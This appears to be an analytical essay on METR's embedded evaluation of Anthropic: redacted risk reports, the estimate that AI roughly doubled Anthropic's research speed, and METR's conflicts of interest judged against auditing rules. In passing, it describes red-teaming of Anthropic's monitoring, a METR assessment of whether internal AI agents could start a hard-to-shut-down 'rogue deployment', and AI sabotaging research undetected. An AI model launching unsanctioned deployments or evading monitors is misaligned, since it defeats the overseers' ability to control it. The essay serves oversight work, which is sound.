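The reviewers saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report, and concluded from them that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR had already found several new weaknesses when it tested parts of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security in March. The public version gave readers too favourable a picture, and only someone who had seen the private version could correct it. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, since details of a weakness can help someone exploit it.

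METR had less information for this review than for the pilot a year earlier. It based the review, which it described as relatively lightweight, solely on the internal Risk Report, without interviews or wider access to company data. METR changed some wording after hearing from Anthropic but kept all its conclusions. Although the review was unflattering, Anthropic did not use its right to veto or redact it.

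### Six evaluators inside Anthropic

Five days before that review appeared, Anthropic announced much closer access for METR. In September, Amodei had promised stronger outside assessment. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic brought six METR employees into its offices and supplied their equipment. 春夏冬 reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's risk assessment team. This access should let them look for evidence that Anthropic has not thought to include in a report, which METR could not do in the October review.

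Anthropic can still require METR to redact some sensitive findings, and can therefore hide the reasons for a negative conclusion. But it can't veto publication of METR's conclusions, as Boero noted in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

Anthropic said it made this arrangement because it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety. Some information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. It therefore wanted evaluators who could see this information and report their evidence and conclusions. They would need expertise in how evaluations go wrong, and should not own shares in the company or depend on it. The next section discusses whether METR is independent in this sense.

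Besides METR, Anthropic is working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with other evaluators, including Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that access mattered, but so did evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests. Embedded investigations are hard for outsiders to repeat because they depend on a company's internal systems.

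### How much AI was speeding up Anthropic

METR was already nine weeks into its most detailed study of Anthropic when the company announced the new access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the project between 12 August and 29 October. It interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the company's use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

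The main question was whether AI was speeding up AI research. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very unsure of this estimate and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The public part of the case rests largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR estimated that scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

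METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It suggested that the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. These explanations have opposite implications for the headline figure, and the index alone isn't enough to tell which is right.

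METR had other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of what Anthropic provided. METR saw measurements from different stages of training, scores for internal models, analyses of how much AI was speeding up the work, and forecasts for a future model. METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

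Lorica reported in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR found no obvious obstacle to the acceleration continuing over the next year. This may be the most important finding in the assessment, because it bears on whether AI could soon improve itself very quickly. But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge whether METR overlooked something.

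Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but thought they were acceptable in exchange for the report. He wanted Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full version. Lorica points out that METR also did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

Outsiders can still dispute the parts they can see. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that the share is less than half. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so the company has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments, and some of the acceleration then comes from that.

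Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to research labour to the power of 0.55, multiplied by research computing power to the power of 0.45. In this model, doubling labour alone speeds up progress by about 46%, while doubling both speeds it up by 100%. AI's contribution to labour would then account for slightly under half of the total speedup.

This objection is plausible. METR found that faster growth in training compute could not explain the acceleration, but that finding doesn't cover computing power used for experiments. Still, the disagreement is partly about what to count as AI's contribution. If Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had made its researchers faster, someone could reasonably attribute the resulting progress to AI as well. Tadepalli thinks the distinction matters for regulation because his account makes limits on research computing power look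 more useful.

### Had Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

METR published the assessment on 5 November together with its review of what Anthropic had written in August about automated R&D. Anthropic had written in the public Risk Report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code in Anthropic's products. Anthropic rated the risk from automated R&D "low" in August, but its best task-based tests had become too easy to be very informative.

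The factor of two matters because Anthropic's threshold for AI research concerns a doubling in the rate of progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the private version of the report differed from the public one. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using the private figures, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 on one of the company's leading indicators. METR thought Anthropic would have informed readers better by describing the result as about two instead of less than two.

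Anthropic's public statement accurately reported its central estimate but made a close judgment sound settled. Someone reading it in August would have had no reason to think that Anthropic itself found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR could correct this because it had both versions and Anthropic let it publish the private figures, which the company could have redacted.

METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. In May, METR had criticised Anthropic for ignoring the period in which AI speeds up research without fully automating it. By November, METR thought Anthropic might already have been well into that period in the summer.

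The public evidence doesn't support a word much stronger than "plausible". METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 runs from almost no acceleration to well past the threshold. The comparison is also inexact, because METR measured against Anthropic's pace from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas Anthropic's February definition used the pace of progress from 2018 to 2024. Cotra went further than her organisation. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, she wrote that, from her reading of METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, the company appeared to have already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration". She wrote this in November, about four months after the date METR's review covered.

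Since February, crossing this threshold has not required Anthropic to pause, but it does help determine whether external review is compulsory. If METR's suspicion is correct, the policy may have required the kind of review that Anthropic had arranged voluntarily. Anthropic still decides whether review is required, and in this case METR, which had access to much of the same evidence, was less sure than the company that its models were below the threshold.

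### The four-company report

METR took a different approach in its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR ran its own evaluations and wrote its own argument, so its conclusions did not depend on how well a company had argued its case.

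In its report, METR considered whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. It found that in February and March the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would be hard to shut down. METR expected this to change substantially within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the assessment in late 2026.

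None of the companies had the right to approve the report, so METR had more control over its text than it later had in the October review of Anthropic. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

In other respects the terms were weaker. The companies could redact private information, and METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR later secured a broader right to tell readers about Anthropic's redactions. Any company could also have left the project before approving the use of its private information, and METR would not have disclosed the departure. METR admitted that it had offered this option partly to protect its working relationships with the companies. For the same reason, it contested relatively few redactions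 and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to the risk.

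## Does helping to write the policies create a conflict of interest?

METR reviews risk reports that Anthropic writes under a policy whose general design METR proposed. Accountants have had rules for decades about people who judge work they helped produce. Those rules help show which of METR's ties to Anthropic matter.

### Independence rules for auditors

Company auditors mainly follow the international code of ethics from the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) and the independence rule of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC rule covers auditors of companies that sell securities to the American public.

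Under the international code, an auditor must be independent in appearance as well as in mind. An honest auditor can still break this rule if an informed outsider would reasonably doubt their honesty. The auditor has to identify anything that threatens independence, assess how serious it is and deal with it. IFA, a British accountancy body with a similar code, describes safeguards as actions that "effectively reduce threats to an acceptable level". If no safeguard is enough, the auditor has to remove the cause or give up the work.

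The SEC asks whether a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would think the auditor capable of impartial judgement. It also bans some arrangements outright, such as an auditor owning shares in a client or keeping the books it will later audit.

Neither set of rules binds METR, which doesn't audit accounts. In 2024, METR asked people not to describe its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude as audits. The IESBA code has a separate part for other kinds of assurance, which is closer to what METR does, but such work needs agreed criteria for measuring a claim. Ajeya Cotra complained in September that nobody has such criteria for the risk of losing control of AI.

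The threats that accountants look for still have close parallels at METR.

| Threat | Typical case in accounting | Closest case at METR |
|---|---|---|
| Self-review | A firm prepares figures and then audits them | ARC Evals advised on Anthropic's first policy; METR reviews reports that the current one requires |
| Advocacy | A firm promotes its client's shares | ARC Evals campaigned for RSPs in general |
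| Financial interest | An auditor owns shares in the client | Anthropic gives METR free use of its models; some METR donors invested in Anthropic |
| Familiarity | An auditor's close relative is a senior manager at the client | METR staff have friends at AI companies; a former METR adviser works at Anthropic |
| Dependence on the client's goodwill | A client threatens to replace an auditor who disagrees with it | Anthropic can end METR's access |

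### Judging one's own work

ARC Evals proposed the framework, promoted it and advised Anthropic on its first policy. Chris Painter, now METR's president, saw a draft of version 3.0 before Anthropic published it. Beth Barnes, who led ARC Evals in 2023, wrote METR's October 2026 review with two co-authors. METR's reviews are therefore not fully separate from the people who worked on the policies.

Under the international code, an accountant faces a self-review threat when they have to rely on an earlier judgement, their own or a colleague's, to reach a new one. Whether METR faces the same threat depends on what it is judging. It could be asked whether Anthropic's policy is good enough, whether Anthropic followed it, or whether Anthropic's estimate of the risk is sound.

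METR's conflict of interest is strongest when it judges whether the policy is good enough. If METR concluded that Anthropic's policy did little to reduce risk, it would be admitting that an idea it promoted had worked out badly at the first company to adopt it. But this wouldn't necessarily make METR too kind to version 3.0. Anthropic had removed the promise to pause, which was central to the 2023 proposal, so people attached to the original might be too hard on the replacement. On the other hand, someone who has read a draft in confidence may find it awkward to condemn the finished policy. Painter told *TIME* that the change was understandable, though he might well have thought so without seeing a draft.

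METR has mostly avoided this question. Its comparison of 12 companies' policies lists the topics each policy covers but doesn't grade them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), from the risk management nonprofit SaferAI, graded 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which covered how each company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process.

SaferAI did not originate RSPs, so it has no credit to protect, but it isn't neutral either. Simeon Campos, who co-wrote the study, argued in 2023 that RSPs were risk management done wrong, and the study's criteria come from the kind of conventional risk management he wanted companies to use. Almost anyone who knows enough to grade these policies has already taken a side on them. Stelling and colleagues' approach has the advantage that readers can challenge the specific criteria they disagree with.

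METR has less of a conflict when it checks whether Anthropic followed its policy. Much of that check concerns plain facts, such as whether the classifiers were running or whether a report came out on time. METR might be embarrassed to find that companies routinely broke their policies, but this would hardly contradict what it wrote as ARC Evals in October 2023, when it said it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

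Compliance is harder to judge when a policy's wording is loose. Anthropic's threshold for AI research needed several clarifications in 2026, and somebody has to decide whether the company has crossed it. A reviewer who helped to develop the framework might read a clause as its designers meant it, while an outsider would rely only on its wording. That could make the reviewer stricter or more lenient.

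METR's reviews mostly assess whether Anthropic's estimate of the risk is sound, and METR's work on the policy matters least for that question. Whether Claude can sabotage research without getting caught does not depend on who first suggested that Anthropic should publish thresholds. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, published in May 2026, examines the major claims in Anthropic's report, starting with whether the report gives enough information to support them. Anthropic wrote that argument, so METR is not reviewing its own work.

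METR has a second self-review problem, which has little to do with RSPs. It uses its own measurements of what models can do when it reviews Anthropic. In May, it agreed, partly on the basis of its own evaluations, that the risk from automated research was very low. If those evaluations underestimated the model's abilities, METR would have been badly placed to notice. This is closer to an accountant auditing figures their own firm prepared than anything ARC Evals did in 2023.

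The problem is likely to grow now that METR staff work inside Anthropic. If Anthropic fixes weaknesses in its monitoring on METR's advice, a later METR review will partly be assessing METR's own suggestions. Auditors face the same problem. The IESBA code stops an audit firm from selling a listed company it audits any other service that might create a self-review threat, but lets auditors give advice on matters that come up during the audit, provided they leave the decisions to the client. METR could use the same distinction. Its job includes pointing out weaknesses in the monitoring, but someone else should design the fixes.

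Advocacy is a smaller worry. ARC Evals promoted a type of policy and later helped other companies write theirs, but it did not campaign for Anthropic as a business. METR does campaign for the kind of work it does now, and in its Frontier Risk Report it called for the whole industry to adopt periodic outside assessments of the risks from internal AI use. If its first few assessments led to public disputes, other companies might refuse to take part, so METR has a reason to want them to go smoothly.

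### Money

The most detailed public case against METR's independence is SE Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), which concludes that METR is not. It relies less on who wrote the policy than on money, friendships and power. Gyges, who writes the *Very Sane AI Newsletter*, published it on 16 September, soon after Dario Amodei had promised to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic and named METR as an example.

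METR takes no cash from AI companies. It is funded mainly by donations, and it refuses any made or directed by employees of the leading AI companies. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. Its first institutional-scale funding came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the initiative raised about $38 million for Canary, a project with RAND to develop tests for dangerous abilities, and about $17 million of that was for METR. In August 2026, METR announced about $71 million in funding commitments.

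Financial auditors, by contrast, take their fees from the companies they audit. The international code tries to limit the resulting conflict of interest. If one listed client provides more than 15% of a firm's fees for two consecutive years, the firm needs an outside accountant to review its work, and if this continues for five years, it normally has to resign. METR has less of a conflict over cash payments than any commercial auditor could.

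METR accepts free tokens, the units of text for which AI companies charge their customers. Gyges argues that tokens worth millions of dollars are a form of payment, but adds that METR is too professional ever to resell them. METR can't pay salaries with tokens, so they give Anthropic less influence over it than cash would, but they still save METR money on research. METR calls the quantity "significant". A dollar value for each company's contribution would let readers judge how much METR would lose if that company stopped providing tokens.

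Gyges also traces METR's funding through its donors. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a major funder of nonprofit work on AI, and its main backers are investors in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in grants to ARC in 2022, when Holden Karnofsky was its co-chief executive and already married to Anthropic's president. METR has mostly cut its tie to Coefficient Giving, Gyges writes, but its recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving paid for. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to end up at METR, but admits having no proof.

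Some of METR's listed supporters have ties to Anthropic investors. Eric Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences, and Jaan Tallinn is the main backer of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has recommended grants to METR. Both men invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, as did Dustin Moskovitz, the main backer of Coefficient Giving.

These links are real, but they are a better reason for disclosure than for disqualification, because it is hard to see how they would soften a review. A donor who owns part of Anthropic would have to care more about his shares than about the danger that led him to fund METR, and METR would have to find out and give in. The same donors might be angrier about a review that missed something than about a harsh one. METR also has many other supporters, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the Pew Charitable Trusts.

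### Personal ties

Paul Christiano had the clearest conflict of anyone in this history. In September 2023, he ran an organisation that had advised on Anthropic's first policy, and he also sat on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helped to oversee that policy. His position resembled that of an audit partner sitting on a client's board, which the SEC would not allow.

That conflict ended before METR reviewed any of Anthropic's risk assessments. ARC Evals left ARC in December 2023, and Christiano left the trust the following April to join the US government's AI Safety Institute. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, had resigned from the trust in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with RAND's policy work. Christiano could have resigned for the same reason when ARC Evals began advising Anthropic.

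Karnofsky's ties matter more now because he helped write the pilot sabotage report that METR reviewed in October 2025, so METR was judging the work of its own former adviser. The SEC makes a member of an audit team wait about a year before taking a senior financial reporting job at the client, because former colleagues may go easy on one another. That rule wouldn't have covered Karnofsky, who had not been a METR reviewer, but METR's reviewers may likewise go easy on a former adviser.

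Friendships may also create a conflict. In a passage that Gyges quotes, METR disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks this disclosure understates the problem. Gyges argues that under the standard for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from judging Anthropic, because an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as conflicted.

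Gyges doesn't name anyone at METR with such a history, and outsiders can't check whether anyone has one. METR discloses that "some" staff have close friends at AI companies, but not whether those staff wrote the review. METR says its policy is to reduce conflicts where it can and to disclose the rest in the relevant report. To be useful, that disclosure has to cover the reviewers' ties to the company they reviewed.

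Gyges makes a sensible suggestion, though it is phrased as a taunt. METR could hire an accounting firm to examine its conflicts of interest and publish the result. The firm wouldn't need to know anything about AI, and it could look at private relationships that METR can't reasonably list on its website.

### Access that Anthropic can withdraw

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges found the comparison so misleading that it looked like an attempt to undermine real oversight, and blamed METR for not correcting it. Bank supervisors answer to the state, which can punish a bank that breaks the rules. METR can publish its findings, but Anthropic can ask it to leave.

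The comparison is poor, mainly because of access rather than money. The agency that supervises national banks in the United States gets most of its income from fees the banks pay, but it doesn't depend on any bank's goodwill, because no bank can refuse to pay or make the examiners leave. METR is in nearly the opposite position, since Anthropic pays it no fee and doesn't have to keep giving it access.

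This objection deserves to be near the top of the list, though Gyges ranks it as the least, because it is the one METR has provided evidence for. METR admitted in May that its need for good working relationships had influenced its four-company assessment, though it stood by its conclusions. One reader commented underneath that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

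Even METR's more aggressive work has depended on an invitation. To Anthropic's credit, one of its employees proposed the exercise in which a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the company's monitoring. A company with more to hide could have chosen not to suggest it.

In October, Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't depend on the company financially or operationally. The six METR employees in its offices use its equipment, internal tools and models. They can't do this work without Anthropic's continued permission, so it is hard to call them operationally independent. Any embedded evaluator would have the same problem unless someone other than the company guaranteed the access.

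Gyges also thinks METR is far too small. METR had told the press that it had about 35 employees, only a fraction of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands. This is a good objection to the idea that METR could oversee Anthropic in general. It is weaker against METR's narrower studies, since a few people were enough to challenge Anthropic's description of its own rate of progress. A small team can investigate a chosen question well, but it will miss most of what it didn't choose to look at, and an evaluator with little time may be tempted to choose questions the company finds easy to answer.

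Because Anthropic announced the arrangement so publicly, expelling METR would now do Anthropic some harm. It could more easily let METR's access shrink by answering questions slowly or deciding that a new project was too sensitive. US securities law partly addresses a similar problem in auditing. A listed company that dismisses its auditor must announce it within four business days and say whether the two had disagreed about the accounts. It must also ask the former auditor to state publicly whether it agrees with the company's description. In METR's four-company assessment, by contrast, any company could drop out early without METR telling anyone.

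### Has METR been lenient?

METR has criticised Anthropic often and seriously, so the crudest version of the charge, that METR mainly wants to please Anthropic, is wrong. If it were right, METR would have had little reason to publish its reviews in May, October and November 2026.

In all five of its reviews, METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall rating of the risk as low or very low, while finding fault with the company's reasoning. An honest reviewer would do this if the risk really was low, but a slightly lenient one might do the same, since criticising an argument harms the company much less than rejecting its conclusion. The lack of a catastrophe so far doesn't show which kind of reviewer METR has been, because even a risk well above "low" would probably not have led to a catastrophe within a few months.

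Readers also can't see everything METR decided not to say. Anthropic did not use its veto over the October review, but reviewers who know that a company has a veto may write more cautiously from the start. A reviewer can also go easy on a company by leaving out a question, even if it is strict about the questions it does ask. Anthropic's February report relied heavily on evidence that the company kept private, including internal tests and a staff survey, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

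The best public check on METR so far has come from critics of its analysis. If Tadepalli is right that METR gave AI too much of the credit for Anthropic's faster progress, METR's error made the situation look more alarming, which one would not expect from a reviewer protecting Anthropic. But Tadepalli could test only the part of the argument that Anthropic had not redacted.

A better test would be to give the same private evidence to a second evaluator with different ties and have it reach a conclusion before seeing METR's. If METR's ratings were regularly lower than the second evaluator's, it would suggest leniency. If they matched, readers would have more reason to trust both evaluators, unless the two shared a blind spot. Cotra's proposal to publish more of the evidence would help in a similar way.

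### What could reduce the conflict

Recusal is the simplest remedy, and METR could apply some of it immediately. It could decline to rate any policy it had advised on, which would change little because it already avoids grading policies. It could also keep anyone who had commented on a draft policy from reviewing the reports written under it. Recusal works less well for METR's president, Painter, and its founder, Barnes. Even if neither worked on a review, the reviewers would be working for people with a stake in the policy.

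A complete withdrawal from reviewing Anthropic would solve the problem but lose the reviewer with the most experience. The shortage of other qualified evaluators is still a good reason to accept an imperfect one, though not to stop looking for others. That reason is weaker than it was, because several organisations are now doing such work with Anthropic or discussing it.

METR could also separate its policy staff from its reviewers, but this would not achieve much in an organisation of about 35 people with the same leaders and office. Its website already lists policy and technical staff separately, and a rule against sharing drafts or discussing live reviews would be easy to add. But even in accounting firms with many thousands of employees, the SEC doesn't let one part of the firm audit a client's books if another part keeps them.

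Using several evaluators would help more, especially if their conflicts differ. Anthropic has started to do this. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), it announced that the consulting firm would test its models and safeguards, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture had no part in inventing RSPs, and its evaluators are less likely to share friends or an office with Anthropic's researchers.

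But Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and in December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic that included training about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. By the standards of financial auditing, that looks like a worse conflict of interest than receiving free tokens. If Accenture and METR reached the same conclusion in their reviews, their agreement would still be worth something, because they would have quite different reasons to be lenient with the company.

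Evaluators may also compete to be agreeable if Anthropic chooses them. Since April, reviewers under its policy have needed the approval of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, much as a committee of independent directors appoints the auditor at a listed US company. The trust could go further by choosing the reviewer itself and replacing it every few years, so that no organisation comes to depend on the relationship.

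Only a legal right of access would remove Anthropic's power to send an evaluator away. Lawmakers have been cautious about creating one. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill. The EU's Code of Practice asks companies to use independent outside evaluators for their riskiest models, unless they search for qualified ones and find none. This exception is understandable given the shortage of qualified evaluators, but it gives companies little reason to help end that shortage.

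A law would also have to settle who pays. Anthropic acknowledged in September that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. The body that inspects US audit firms, for example, gets its money from a compulsory fee on listed companies, which can't reduce their payments after a bad inspection. A similar fee on AI developers could support several evaluators and let METR pay for its own tokens. It wouldn't address friendships, or the fact that few people understand these systems well enough to judge them and many of those people have worked for the companies or expect to.
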